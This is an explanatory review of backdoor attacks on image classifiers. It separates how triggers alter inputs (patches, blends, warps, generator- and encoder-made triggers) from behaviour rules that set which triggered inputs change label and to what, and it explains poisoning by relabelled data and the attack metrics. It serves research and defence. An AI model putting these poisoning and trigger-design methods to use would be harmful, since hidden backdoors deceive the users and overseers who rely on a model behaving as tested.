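# Backdoor Triggers and Backdoor Behaviours: Why the Same Trigger Can Produce Different Effects

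## What a backdoor is and what the separation claim says

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but produces an output the attacker chose when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, two models that read handwritten digits could share the same trigger, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the picture. One might output 0 for every digit with that pixel, while the other outputs the next digit up, so that a 3 with the pixel comes out as 4 and a 9 as 0.

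Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the next-digit program in *BadNets*, an early demonstration of backdoors in neural networks. The always-0 program is invented, but it closely resembles their other digit attack, which made the network classify one chosen digit as another.

An attacker therefore has to decide how the trigger alters the input and what the model does with the altered input. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, presented at the ACM CCS security conference in 2024, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) hold that these choices are separate and that making one generally leaves the other free. This claim is less obvious than the digit example suggests, because it depends on what "free" means.

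### How training plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues used, each picture is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values, and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. Their classifier is a neural network that passes the pixel values through successive layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for each digit. It returns the digit with the highest probability as the label. The network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine what the arithmetic computes.

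Training sets the network's weights. The trainer supplies pictures with their correct labels (MNIST has 60,000 for this purpose), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. The trainer then tests the network on pictures not used in training. Gu and colleagues' network without a backdoor reached 99.5% accuracy on this test.

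This procedure does not check that the supplied labels are true. Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, made copies with the bright pixel added, gave each copy the label they wanted the network to output, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. The network still learns to read digits from the unmarked images. The labels on the marked copies conflict with those on the originals, and the network can fit both only by making its output depend on the pixel. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is dark in all the original images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes the result as a model that has learned two tasks at once, the main one and the attacker's.

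The always-0 and next-digit classifiers could be trained on the same pictures, including the marked copies. Only the labels on the marked copies would differ, so a marked 3 would be labelled 0 for the first classifier and 4 for the second.

An attacker may also want the mark to have no effect on some images. Suppose the mark should make the network read 7s as 0 without changing how it reads other digits. The attacker then adds marked copies of the other digits with their true labels, which teach the network to ignore the pixel on those digits. Ma and colleagues use the term "cover samples" for correctly labelled images that carry the trigger.

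Relabelling is the simplest way to plant a backdoor, but not the only one. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) contrasts dirty-label attacks, which change the labels of the altered images, with clean-label attacks, which keep the original labels and so have to teach the association without mismatched images and labels. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, points out that an attacker who controls the whole training process can even edit the weights directly. However the backdoor was planted, a description of it has to include both the trigger and the response.

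### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers judge a backdoored classifier by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images for which it gives the attacker's output, counting only images on which the trigger is meant to work.

Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because the victim can measure it. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who pays someone else to train a network, tests it on their own images, and rejects it if its accuracy falls below an agreed figure. Those images carry no trigger, so a network that misbehaves only on triggered images passes. The next-digit network would have passed because its accuracy on clean digits matched the honestly trained network's, even though it gave the attacker's label for more than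 99% of marked digits.

The formula for attack success rate has to match the backdoor's behaviour. Let f be the model, x an image, y its true class and T the trigger function, which turns x into the triggered image T(x). The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common formula, which counts how often f(T(x)) equals one fixed target label. This formula suits the always-0 classifier. If it were applied to the next-digit classifier with 0 as the target, it would count only the marked 9s, and a flawless attack would score about 10%.

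Popovic and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the target depend on the true class. An attack succeeds on an image when f(T(x)) = c(y), where the target function c (φ in their notation) maps each true class to the output the attacker wants. For the always-0 classifier, c(y) = 0 for every y. For the next-digit classifier, c(y) = y + 1, with 9 going to 0. Both attacks can now score 100%, but nobody can compute the score without first stating what the trigger is supposed to do.

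Papers also differ on whether the success rate should count images that already belong to the target class. Popovic and colleagues count them, and note that some others leave them out. Suppose that zeros make up a tenth of the test images. Under the always-0 rule, a clean classifier that ignores the bright pixel "succeeds" on about 10% of images because it reads zeros as zeros, and on almost none if the zeros are left out. The next-digit rule avoids this issue because no digit is its own successor. For strong attacks the discrepancy is small, as Popovic and colleagues say. A classifier that outputs 0 for all marked zeros and for 95% of the other marked digits scores 95.5% if zeros are counted and 95% if they are not. For a weak attack, the discrepancy could be mistaken for a real difference between two behaviours.

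An attack can also have a high success rate even if the trigger works on inputs where it should have no effect. A model meant to turn only marked 7s into 0 might turn every marked digit into 0 and still score 100%, because the rate is measured only on 7s. Ma and colleagues therefore also report how often the trigger produces the attacker's output on images where it should have no effect. In one of their tests on traffic signs, the trigger was meant to work only in pictures showing rain. The attack success rate was 98.9%, and the trigger wrongly took effect on 1.1% of the pictures without rain.

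### The claim and its converse

Ma and colleagues define a trigger type by the function T, which is how the attacker adds the trigger to an image. A backdoor type is a class of behaviour rules, where each rule determines which triggered inputs activate the backdoor (the activation condition) and what output they get (the target function). They summarise trigger design as "apply on input" and backdoor-type design as "regulate model", and they describe backdoor types as "generally orthogonal" to trigger types.

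Their paper introduces a new behaviour, in which the trigger works only alongside a feature that appears across many classes, such as rain on a road sign or a smile on a face. Most of their experiments use a plain trigger, a small white square, so that readers can attribute the results to the behaviour and not to an ingenious trigger. This argument works only if trigger and behaviour are separate, which is why they insist on the distinction.

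The distinction took some years to settle and still isn't universal. Gu and colleagues already used two functions in their formal definition, one that tests whether an input carries the trigger and one that gives the attacker's label, but they didn't argue for the distinction. The 2020 review by Gao and colleagues has a single list of "backdoor variants", which includes the size and transparency of the trigger alongside the number of target labels. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) puts backdoor type and trigger type under separate headings. (Yansong Gao co-wrote the review, this paper and the one that states the claim.) The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the two. Its entry for *backdoor poisoning attack* mentions a behaviour that the adversary selects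 and, separately, a pattern in the inputs. But *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) still classes triggers themselves as source-specific or source-agnostic, depending on whether they work only on images from certain classes. Ma and colleagues would call that a property of the backdoor type.

Ma and colleagues explain "orthogonal" by saying that different triggers can achieve the same backdoor type. The two digit classifiers illustrate the converse, that the same trigger can produce different behaviours. Ma and colleagues don't state this converse as a general claim, but they come close when they remark that several backdoors in one model may share a trigger, as in the next-digit attack.

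The claim that each trigger can produce several behaviours needs stating separately because it does not follow from each behaviour having several possible triggers. An attacker might have five triggers, all of which can produce the always-0 behaviour and four of which can also produce the next-digit behaviour. Each behaviour then has several possible triggers, as Ma and colleagues say, but an attacker committed to the fifth trigger can produce only the always-0 behaviour. Experiments that swap triggers under a single behaviour cannot rule out such a case.

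Research on backdoors uses the word "orthogonal" in several senses. For Ma and colleagues, and for Abbasi and colleagues when they sort attacks along "multiple, often orthogonal, axes", it means that an attacker can select one thing independently of another. The separation claim uses this sense. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, use the word for an angle between two gradients. They compute the gradient of the loss (the direction in which small changes to the weights alter the loss fastest) once for triggered images and once for clean ones, and take an angle of roughly 70 degrees between them as a sign of orthogonality. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) both cite this property,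 while *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses "trigger orthogonality" to mean a near-zero weighted product between the trigger vector and the class-mean vector. Zhang and colleagues' measurements show that an attacker can be free to choose a behaviour even when the gradients are far from perpendicular. With the same patch as trigger, the angle was about 78 to 80 degrees when images of every class responded, and only 47 to 50 degrees when images of a single class did. (They also changed the training method for the single-class attacks, so the behaviour may not account for the whole drop.) The patch worked in both cases, with attack success rates above 91% throughout.

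### Three strengths of the claim

"Generally orthogonal" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

The weakest reading of the separation claim is separate description, which means that the trigger and the behaviour can each be specified without mentioning the other. The digit example meets this condition, since "make the corner pixel bright" doesn't mention a label and "output the next digit" doesn't mention a pixel. This is a claim about definitions, so no attack success rate can establish it. It would fail for a trigger whose recipe depended on the target label, or for a behaviour whose activation condition could just as well be counted as part of the trigger.

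A stronger reading is realisability, which says that for any trigger function and any behaviour rule some model carries out the pair. Such a model has to satisfy three conditions:

- f(x) = y for every clean image x;
- f(T(x)) = c(y) for every image that meets the activation condition;
- f(T(x)) = y for every other image.

A single trigger and behaviour that no model could combine would refute the separation claim, while a successful experiment proves it only for the pair tested. The claim requires only that some function, of whatever size, meet the three conditions. The scenario that Gu and colleagues describe is more constrained, because the user fixes the network's architecture and the attacker can change only the weights. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

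The strongest reading is equal performance, which means that any trigger combined with any behaviour works as well as any other combination, with similar clean accuracy and attack success rate. If this holds and at least one combination works, realisability holds too. Realisability does not imply equal performance, because a pair may be possible and still work badly.

Ma and colleagues tested a small part of this. They kept the rain-dependent behaviour on traffic signs and replaced the white square with a trigger that warps the picture or one that imitates a reflection. Clean accuracy and attack success were "relatively comparable" across the three triggers, though the white square did best. This is decent evidence that the three triggers perform about equally well, but not exactly equally, for one behaviour on one set of images. The converse remains untested because they didn't vary the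 behaviour.

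## The trigger: how an input is altered

The trigger function T takes an image and returns an image of the same size. For the digit classifiers, it only brightens the corner pixel, which anyone could do in an image editor without a classifier.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) also treats a trigger as a function from images to images, but defines it more narrowly by adding two requirements. The altered image has to be close to the original under some distance measure, and the model has to give it one particular target label with probability close to 1. The second requirement makes the model's response part of the definition. The bright pixel would then count as a trigger for the always-0 classifier but not for the next-digit classifier, which assigns marked digits ten different labels. This definition suits a paper about finding other patterns that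 activate an existing backdoor. To test the separation claim, however, T has to stand for the alteration alone, because otherwise the definition would already decide whether the claim is true.

A few backdoors have no T, so the attacker has no alteration to apply to arbitrary inputs. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes one such attack, in which the attacker picks a single photograph of a face. The model learns to give the target label for that photograph and for near copies, in which each colour value differs by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

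Most triggers do come from a function, and a very small image is enough to show how the main kinds work. Let x be a 3 by 3 picture with grey values from 0 (black) to 100 (white). It shows a vertical bar, a crude digit 1:

```
  0   80    0
  0   80    0
  0   80    0
```

### Patches

A patch overwrites part of the picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the operation as

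T(x) = x(1 − m) + pm

where p is a pattern, m is a mask with one number for each pixel, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. In a plain patch every number in the mask is 0 or 1. The formula returns the original pixel where m is 0 and the pattern where m is 1. To brighten the bottom right pixel, the attacker sets m to 1 there and to 0 everywhere else, and gives p the value 100 at that spot. The pixel becomes 0 × (1 − 1) + 100 × 1 = 100:

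```
  0   80    0
  0   80    0
  0   80  100
```

The mask sets where the picture changes and the pattern sets what appears there, and neither depends on x. The pattern completely replaces whatever is under the mask and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so the corner would be 100 whether it had started at 0 or at 70. Usually only a small part of the picture is lost. For example, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares its method with a patch 20 pixels wide on pictures 224 pixels wide, which covers about 0.8% of the picture.

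Such simple patches remain in use. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence on two separate triggers, a 3 by 3 black-and-white patch in the bottom right corner and a single white pixel near the middle of the picture.

A patch's position and size can also vary from image to image. When Gu and colleagues moved from digits to US traffic signs, their triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The signs appear at different places and sizes in the photographs, so a mask in a fixed position would often have missed them. Gu and colleagues placed and scaled the sticker using the dataset's bounding boxes, which are rectangles that mark where each sign is. They couldn't match the sign's angle because the dataset doesn't record it. In the formula,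 m and p then vary with the photograph, although the sticker's design stays the same.

### Blending

Blending uses the same formula with fractions in the mask. If m has the same value α at every pixel, somewhere between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αp

and every pixel of the result mixes the picture with the pattern. Chen and colleagues applied it to photographs of faces with two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. For the small picture, let p be a chequerboard and α be 0.2:

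```
        p                    T(x)
100    0  100          20   64   20
  0  100    0           0   84    0
100    0  100          20   64   20
```

The centre pixel, for instance, becomes 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 100 = 84.

The pattern p and the weight α are the same for every image, and the change can reach every pixel. The original image remains everywhere at reduced contrast, so someone who knew p and α could recover it, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting αp and dividing by 1 − α. This method can't recover pixels hidden by an opaque patch.

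Blending also limits how much any pixel can change. Abad and colleagues point out that the difference between x and T(x) is α(x − p), so no pixel changes by more than α times the full range of values. In the example that limit is 20, and the black corners reach it. Li and colleagues measured changes that fit the formula. They blended their 20-pixel square into photographs at a weight of 0.1, which allows a change of at most 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the largest change to a pixel averaged 23.4, compared with 235.6 when the square was fully opaque.

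Li and colleagues blended only the square and left the rest of the photograph unchanged, so their trigger is both a patch and a blend. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses the same small patch in two attacks, opaque in the first and blended at a weight of 0.2 in the second. An earlier formula from Chen and colleagues covers both patches and blends. To add a pair of glasses to a face, they keep the original pixels wherever the glasses picture is transparent and blend with weight α everywhere else. With α = 1 the result is an ordinary patch, and with no transparent region it is a blend over the whole picture.

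The weight can differ between training and testing. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues mixed the glasses into the training photographs at α = 0.2 and tested the model on faces with the glasses fully opaque. This attack has two trigger functions, one for training and one for testing. The attack success rate depends on how the model responds to the second, although the model learned only from the first. Chatterjee and colleagues include another example, in which the altered training images carry a smooth pattern and a patch, but the test images carry only the patch. A complete description of such attacks has to give both trigger functions instead of a single T.

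### Warping

Patches and blends both bring a pattern in from outside. Warping has no pattern. It shifts the contents of the picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet and pulled. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write this trigger as

T(x) = W(x, M)

where M is a warping field and W is the procedure that resamples the picture. The field holds two numbers for each pixel of the new picture, a horizontal and a vertical offset. Together they give the place in the old picture from which that pixel takes its value.

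The attacker makes one field and uses it for every image. The construction has four steps:

1. Lay a k by k grid of control points over the picture and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point.
2. Divide all these numbers by their mean absolute value, so that their average size is 1, and multiply them by a strength s.
3. Upsample the grid to the size of the picture, using a smooth interpolation between the control points to give every pixel its own offsets.
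4. Clip the offsets so that no pixel takes its value from outside the picture.

Nguyen and Tran used a 4 by 4 grid and a strength of 0.5 in their main experiments. For the 3 by 3 picture, a 2 by 2 grid with a control point at each corner is enough. Suppose the horizontal draws are 0.4 for both top corners and −0.4 for both bottom corners, and the vertical draws also have size 0.4. Dividing the horizontal draws by the mean absolute value gives 1 and −1, and multiplying by a strength of 0.5 gives 0.5 and −0.5. If the unit is one pixel, upsampling gives the top row an offset of half a pixel to the right, the middle row none, and the bottom row half a pixel to the left. The vertical offsets don't change this picture because each of its columns is uniform.

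The top left pixel now takes its value from a point halfway between the first two pixels of its row, which gives (0 + 80)/2 = 40. The pixel beside it also gets 40, from halfway between the second and third. The top right pixel would reach past the edge, so clipping holds it at the last pixel, which is 0. The bottom row works the same way in mirror image:

```
 40   40    0
  0   80    0
  0   40   40
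```

The bar now leans. A sampling point usually falls between four pixels, so W averages them, giving nearer pixels more weight. Nguyen and Tran do this with PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.grid_sample`, which takes a sampling location for every output pixel, in coordinates where (−1, −1) is the top left of the input.

Every value in the warped picture is an average of values from the original, so a warp can't make any pixel brighter than the brightest original pixel. The patch, by contrast, put a 100 into a picture whose maximum was 80. A warp also leaves a uniformly grey picture unchanged and has the most effect near sharp edges, so the same field M changes pixel values differently in different images. The limit on how much a blend can change a pixel doesn't apply to warps. Abad and colleagues remark that for warps there may be no measure of distance under which the change counts as small.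 The half-pixel shift in the example changed some pixels by 40, twice the most that the blend could, although a viewer would notice only a slight lean.

If an altered image T(x) can be identical to an ordinary image, the model cannot distinguish the two. Nguyen and Tran ruled out rotations and other distortions that come from moving a camera, because a picture altered that way could be identical to an unaltered photograph of the same scene from another position. Gu and colleagues addressed the same problem by checking that the corner of every digit image was dark.

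### Triggers computed for each image

A sample-specific trigger has a pattern that differs from one image to the next. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack keeps the patch formula but takes the mask and pattern from a generator g, a neural network whose input is the image itself:

T(x) = x(1 − m(x)) + p(x)m(x), where g(x) = (m(x), p(x))

The generator first compresses the picture into an internal representation, then expands that into an output the same size as the picture. Nguyen and Tran train one such network for the mask and another for the pattern.

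A much simpler rule can stand in for g. Suppose that the pattern is the picture itself after a quarter turn, blended in at a weight of 0.2. For the vertical bar, the pattern is then a horizontal bar:

```
       p(x)                  T(x)
  0    0    0           0   64    0
 80   80   80          16   80   16
  0    0    0           0   64    0
```

If the picture had shown a horizontal bar, the same rule would have given a vertical pattern. The attacker fixes one function T for all pictures, but the pattern depends on the picture x. The location of the change can also depend on x, since the generator may return a different mask for each image. How much of the picture remains at each pixel depends on that mask.

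Nguyen and Tran call an attack input-aware if the trigger is a function of the clean image. Taken literally, this would admit a fixed patch, because a constant is also a function of the image. They therefore define a strict version, which includes a diversity condition. There must be some number ε above 0 such that, for every two different images x and x′,

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ > ε

where the double bars measure the size of a difference. The triggers for two images have to differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the images. A fixed patch gives a ratio of 0 and fails. The quarter turn gives a ratio of exactly 1, because turning two pictures doesn't change how far apart they are. (The strict version also requires a trigger made for one image to fail on other images, but that is a condition on the classifier's response.) To enforce diversity, Nguyen and Tran add the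 inverse of this ratio to the loss during training. When they removed that term, the generator produced the same pattern for every image.

Li and colleagues get a different trigger for each image by hiding a string of characters in the picture. An encoder E, again a neural network, takes the image and the string b and returns an image that looks much the same:

T(x) = E(x, b)

They follow the settings of *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), a system that hides web links in photographs so that a camera can read them from a print or a screen. In both cases, the encoder is trained together with a decoder. The encoder must keep the altered picture close to the original, and the decoder must recover the hidden string from it. The attack uses only the encoder.

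As a miniature version, imagine an encoder that hides three bits in the left column of the picture by making a pixel odd for a 1 and even for a 0. Hiding 101 in the vertical bar gives

```
  1   80    0
  0   80    0
  1   80    0
```

If a picture's left column were 7, 7, 7, it would become 7, 6, 7. The same string changes the first picture by +1, 0, +1 and the second by 0, −1, 0, because what the encoder adds or subtracts depends on the values already there.

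A real encoder spreads its changes over the whole picture. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that the largest change to any pixel in a picture averaged 83 on the scale of 0 to 255, about a third of the figure for the opaque patch. They also report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.2 for the encoder, 25.6 for the patch and 45.8 for the blended square. This ratio is higher when the average squared difference between two pictures is smaller. By this measure, the encoder changes a picture about as much as the patch does, but it doesn't completely hide any part of the picture.

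Li and colleagues give a formal definition of "sample-specific". Let τ(T(x)) stand for the trigger contained in the altered image. (They write G for the function that alters the image and T for the trigger it contains.) An attack is sample-specific if and only if, for every two different images x and x′,

τ(T(x)) ≠ τ(T(x′))

This condition is weaker than the diversity condition because any difference, however small, is enough. But it must hold for every pair of images, and the miniature encoder doesn't meet it because it makes the same change to any two images whose left columns are entirely even.

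The definition also depends on what counts as "the trigger contained in" an image. Li and colleagues give blending as an example of a trigger that is not sample-specific, since the pattern p is the same every time. But they describe their own triggers as additive noise, the difference between T(x) and x. By that measure, the trigger in a blended image is α(p − x), which varies with the image, so blending would be sample-specific too.

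The same ambiguity explains why papers describe warping differently. Nguyen and Tran stress that the attacker picks one fixed field for all images. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) places WaNet among the "dynamic" triggers, which vary with the input. Both descriptions are accurate, because the same field changes the pixels of each image differently. T is the same under both descriptions, which differ only in how they divide T(x) into a picture and a trigger.

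### One trigger and its family

A trigger family is a formula with settings left open. One trigger is what the attacker has after filling them in.

| Family | Settings that determine one trigger | What varies with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Mask and pattern | Nothing, unless the patch follows an object |
| Blend | Pattern and weight α | Nothing |
| Warp | The whole field M; grid size and strength are not enough | Pixel differences, but not the field |
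| Input-aware | Weights of the trained generator | Pattern, and possibly mask |
| Encoder | Weights of the trained encoder, and the string | The noise that carries the string |

Some of these families are very large. The StegaStamp prototype recovers 56 bits after error correction, so an encoder with that capacity could supply a different trigger function for each of about 72 quadrillion strings.

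A backdoor normally responds to one trigger and not to its whole family. Chen and colleagues tested their models with the wrong pattern or the wrong pair of glasses, and the models did not mistakenly give any of these images the target label. Nguyen and Tran trained their warping models to ignore other random fields. To check that their results did not depend on the choice of field, they also trained eight models with eight different fields on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the results hardly varied. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* has 200 backdoored networks for each kind of attack, and a random seed fixes the warping field for each network. Eight or 200 fields are fair evidence that warping triggers work as a family, but a result for one white square supports a conclusion about patches in general only if there is reason to think the square is typical.

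Attacks with the same name can use different triggers. Chatterjee and colleagues include WaNet among their triggers, but they describe a separate control grid for each image, with only the strength fixed at 0.5. If those grids are random, the model has to respond to a general kind of warp, whereas a model trained with the original WaNet responds to a single warp and treats others as harmless. Although the two attacks share a formula, a model that had learned one probably wouldn't handle the other correctly.

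### Where a target class can enter

None of the five formulas contains the true class y, the target function c or a condition for responding. An attacker can therefore specify a patch's mask and pattern, or a warp's field, before deciding what the model should do with the altered input. In the WaNet paper, Nguyen and Tran define T and c as separate functions and add that the attacks after *BadNets* mostly changed T or the way of planting the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues likewise list kinds of trigger separately from the attacker's goals. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* draws the target class and the seed for the warping field separately at random for each backdoored network.

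The encoder is a partial exception, because T can contain the target class. Li and colleagues describe the hidden string as representing the target label, by name or by number. But they also allow a random character, and the encoder treats any string as a sequence of bits. An attacker could hide "0" in the training pictures and label them all 7, and the classifier would learn to classify such pictures as 7. The encoder also does not depend on which classes the classifier uses. One that Li and colleagues had trained on photographs of faces worked almost equally well for an attack on ImageNet.

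Naming the string after the target is therefore only a convention for an all-to-one behaviour. But for a next-class behaviour, a string that named the target would have to change from class to class. The attacker would then need to know y before altering the picture, and T would no longer be a function of the image alone. Using one arbitrary string for every class avoids this.

In the input-aware attack, the target class can affect the trigger through training. The mask generator is trained first and then fixed. The pattern generator is trained together with the classifier, using a shared loss that includes a term for how far the classifier's output on T(x) is from the target label. The finished generator can be used without knowing the target, but training with a different target might have given it different weights and so different patterns. When Nguyen and Tran changed the target from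 a single class to the class after each input's own, they used the new labels in this joint training. The triggers in their two experiments come from the same family but may differ, so comparing the experiments does not isolate the effect of the behaviour.

*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) uses a trigger function T(c, x) that takes a single target class c as well as the image x. The attacker chooses c when altering the image, and a generative network produces a pattern meant to make the model classify the image as c. With c fixed, T is an ordinary trigger function, so the attack amounts to a family of triggers, one per class, and choosing the target also determines the trigger.

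## The behaviour rule: which inputs respond and with what output

A trigger function T only alters images. The rest of a backdoor's description is its behaviour rule, which consists of an activation condition, written here as a set of images A, and a target function c. A model f follows the rule perfectly if f(x) = y for every clean image x, f(T(x)) = c(y) for every x in A, and f(T(x)) = y for every x outside A.

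For the always-0 classifier, A contains all images. For a classifier that changes only the labels of marked 7s to 0, A contains the images of 7s, and c(7) = 0.

When A consists of whole classes, the attacker can put the restriction in the target function c instead. For example, "turn only marked 7s into 0" describes the same outputs as putting all images in A and setting c(7) = 0 and c(y) = y for every other digit. This doesn't work if A splits a class, as in "turn only marked 7s on black paper into 0", because c depends only on the true class and so gives all 7s the same target.

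### Earlier versions of the formula

Gu and colleagues formally define a backdoor using two functions. P(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and l(x) is the label the attacker chooses for x. Whenever P(x) = 1, the backdoored network must output l(x), which must differ from the output of an honestly trained network.

Because the outputs must differ, P has to combine the test for the trigger with the activation condition when only some classes should respond. For example, if only marked 7s should be classified as 0, the network must still classify a marked 3 as 3, as an honest network would, so P must return 0 for the marked 3. The function l is also broader than c, since it takes the whole image and could give two 7s different outputs.

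Nguyen and Tran need no activation condition for their warping attack because every triggered image activates the backdoor. They write f(B(x)) = c(y), where B is the injection function and c is the target label function. *Marksman Backdoor* uses the same two functions with different letters. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on repairing backdoored networks, calls the alteration "poison(x)" and lets the attacker's target depend on the altered image, which is closer to Gu and colleagues' l.

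The division also appears outside image classification. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023), which covers models that process computer programs, describes two steps in making a poisoned training example. A "trigger operation" adds the trigger to the input, and a "target operation" changes the corresponding output. If some inputs already contain the trigger, the attacker can skip the trigger operation and change only the outputs.

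### Rules that depend on the class

In an all-to-one attack, c is constant, so every triggered image gets the same target class t. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class and is usually the next of the K classes in order, as in the next-digit attack.

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) places all-to-one and all-to-all attacks in one family by counting the different targets. An attack is all-to-X if c takes X different values, so all-to-one has X = 1 and all-to-all has X = K. An attacker who sends the digits 0 to 3 to class 8, 4 to 6 to class 1, and 7 to 9 to class 5 has X = 3. The trigger is the same for every group, and only the true class determines the target. The count doesn't fully define an attack, because the function that leaves every class unchanged also takes K different values but describes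 no backdoor.

A source-specific attack works only on inputs from chosen classes. If it has one source class and one target class, it is a one-to-one attack, such as making a model classify stop signs that carry the trigger as speed-limit signs.

The broadest family of this kind comes from Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, a paper on detecting backdoors. They call it X2X, for an arbitrary number of source classes, each with an arbitrary target. An X2X attack consists of one trigger function and a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a source class and t its target. Two conditions apply:

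- s and t are different in every pair;
- no source class appears in more than one pair.

Without the second condition, an attacker could require a marked 7 to be classified as both 0 and 1. The set {(7, 0)} is a one-to-one attack. The pairs (1, 0), (2, 0), ..., (9, 0) form an all-to-one attack, and the pairs (0, 1), (1, 2), ..., (8, 9), (9, 0) form the next-digit attack.

Xiang and colleagues define a successful attack by low error on clean images and on triggered images from the source classes. They set no condition for triggered images from other classes, so the always-0 classifier would count as a perfect {(7, 0)} attack. Ma and colleagues also omit this condition from their formal definition of class-dependent backdoors, although they write that the model should behave normally on triggered inputs from non-source classes. The third requirement in the general form adds the missing condition.

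### Untargeted rules

A target function gives one output per class, but an attacker may only want the model to be wrong. Gu and colleagues call such an attack untargeted and count it as successful whenever the model misclassifies a triggered input. To include this case, the general form can replace the single output c(y) with a set of acceptable outputs C(y), so that the second requirement becomes that f(T(x)) belongs to C(y). This set has one member for a targeted rule and contains every class except y for an untargeted rule.

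The next-digit classifier also meets this untargeted requirement, because it is wrong about every marked digit. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) further requires the wrong answers to be spread evenly over the acceptable classes, and the next-digit rule's are not. Its "full range" attack accepts any wrong class, while its "narrow range" attack accepts only a fixed number of classes near the true one, by a measure the attacker picks. If nearness meant numerical order, a marked 5 might be classified as 3, 4, 6 or 7 but never as 0. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same picture, so the spread is across different pictures of 5s.

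In an experiment in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues gave each marked traffic sign a randomly selected wrong label, solely to lower accuracy. The signs had three classes, so C(y) had only two members. Wu and Zhang believe that all earlier backdoor attacks were targeted, but this attack was not.

### A target chosen at test time

*Marksman Backdoor* borrows the word "payload" from research on malware and hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to computer chips. In those fields, the trigger determines when an attack activates and the payload determines what it does. For a classifier, the payload is roughly the behaviour rule. The paper also uses the word for the "causal association between the trigger and the target label" that training produces. That association differs from the rule, which exists as soon as the attacker decides on it, whether or not a model has been trained.

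The paper treats all-to-one and all-to-all as the two common payloads. In both, the attacker settles the target for each image before training. Its own payload leaves the choice open:

f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c and every image x

Here c is a single class, not a function. For each choice of c, the equation describes an all-to-one rule, so a digit classifier with this payload implements ten such rules. Wu and Zhang also interpret the attack as several backdoors in one model.

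*T-Backdoor* (2026), which concerns networks that process timed pulses, has a related setting with a fixed list of triggers. Its target function assigns a class to each numbered trigger, so trigger 1 might always produce class 4 and trigger 2 always produce class 9, whatever the true class. Wang and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both exclude such multi-trigger attacks from their families and regard them as combinations of all-to-one attacks. These attacks do not support the separation claim, because getting different outputs from different triggers does not show that one trigger can produce different behaviours.

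### Attribute-conditioned rules

All the rules so far treat the images of a class alike, or at least allow the same outputs for all of them. Ma and colleagues' horizontal class backdoor divides each class by an attribute of the images. Suppose an attacker wants a face-recognition system to identify anyone who wears sunglasses and smiles as the administrator. The sunglasses are the trigger and the smile is the attribute. The system should still correctly identify people who only wear sunglasses or only smile.

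For the formal definition, Ma and colleagues split the dataset into effective samples, which have the attribute, and non-effective samples, which don't. Call these sets E and N, and let t be the target class. The backdoored model has to satisfy

- f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t for every x in E;
- f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = y for every x in N.

This is the general form with A = E and a constant target function. The novelty is the attribute that separates E from N. It has to be irrelevant to the model's main task, as a smile is to a person's identity, and it has to occur in images of different classes, though not in every class. For handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues used white digits on black paper. In their face dataset, only some people appear with an open mouth or eyeglasses, and the attack still worked.

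The word "horizontal" comes from imagining the dataset as a table in which each class is a column. A source-specific rule selects whole columns, while an attribute selects a row that runs across them. An attacker can combine the two so that the trigger works only on pictures of certain people smiling.

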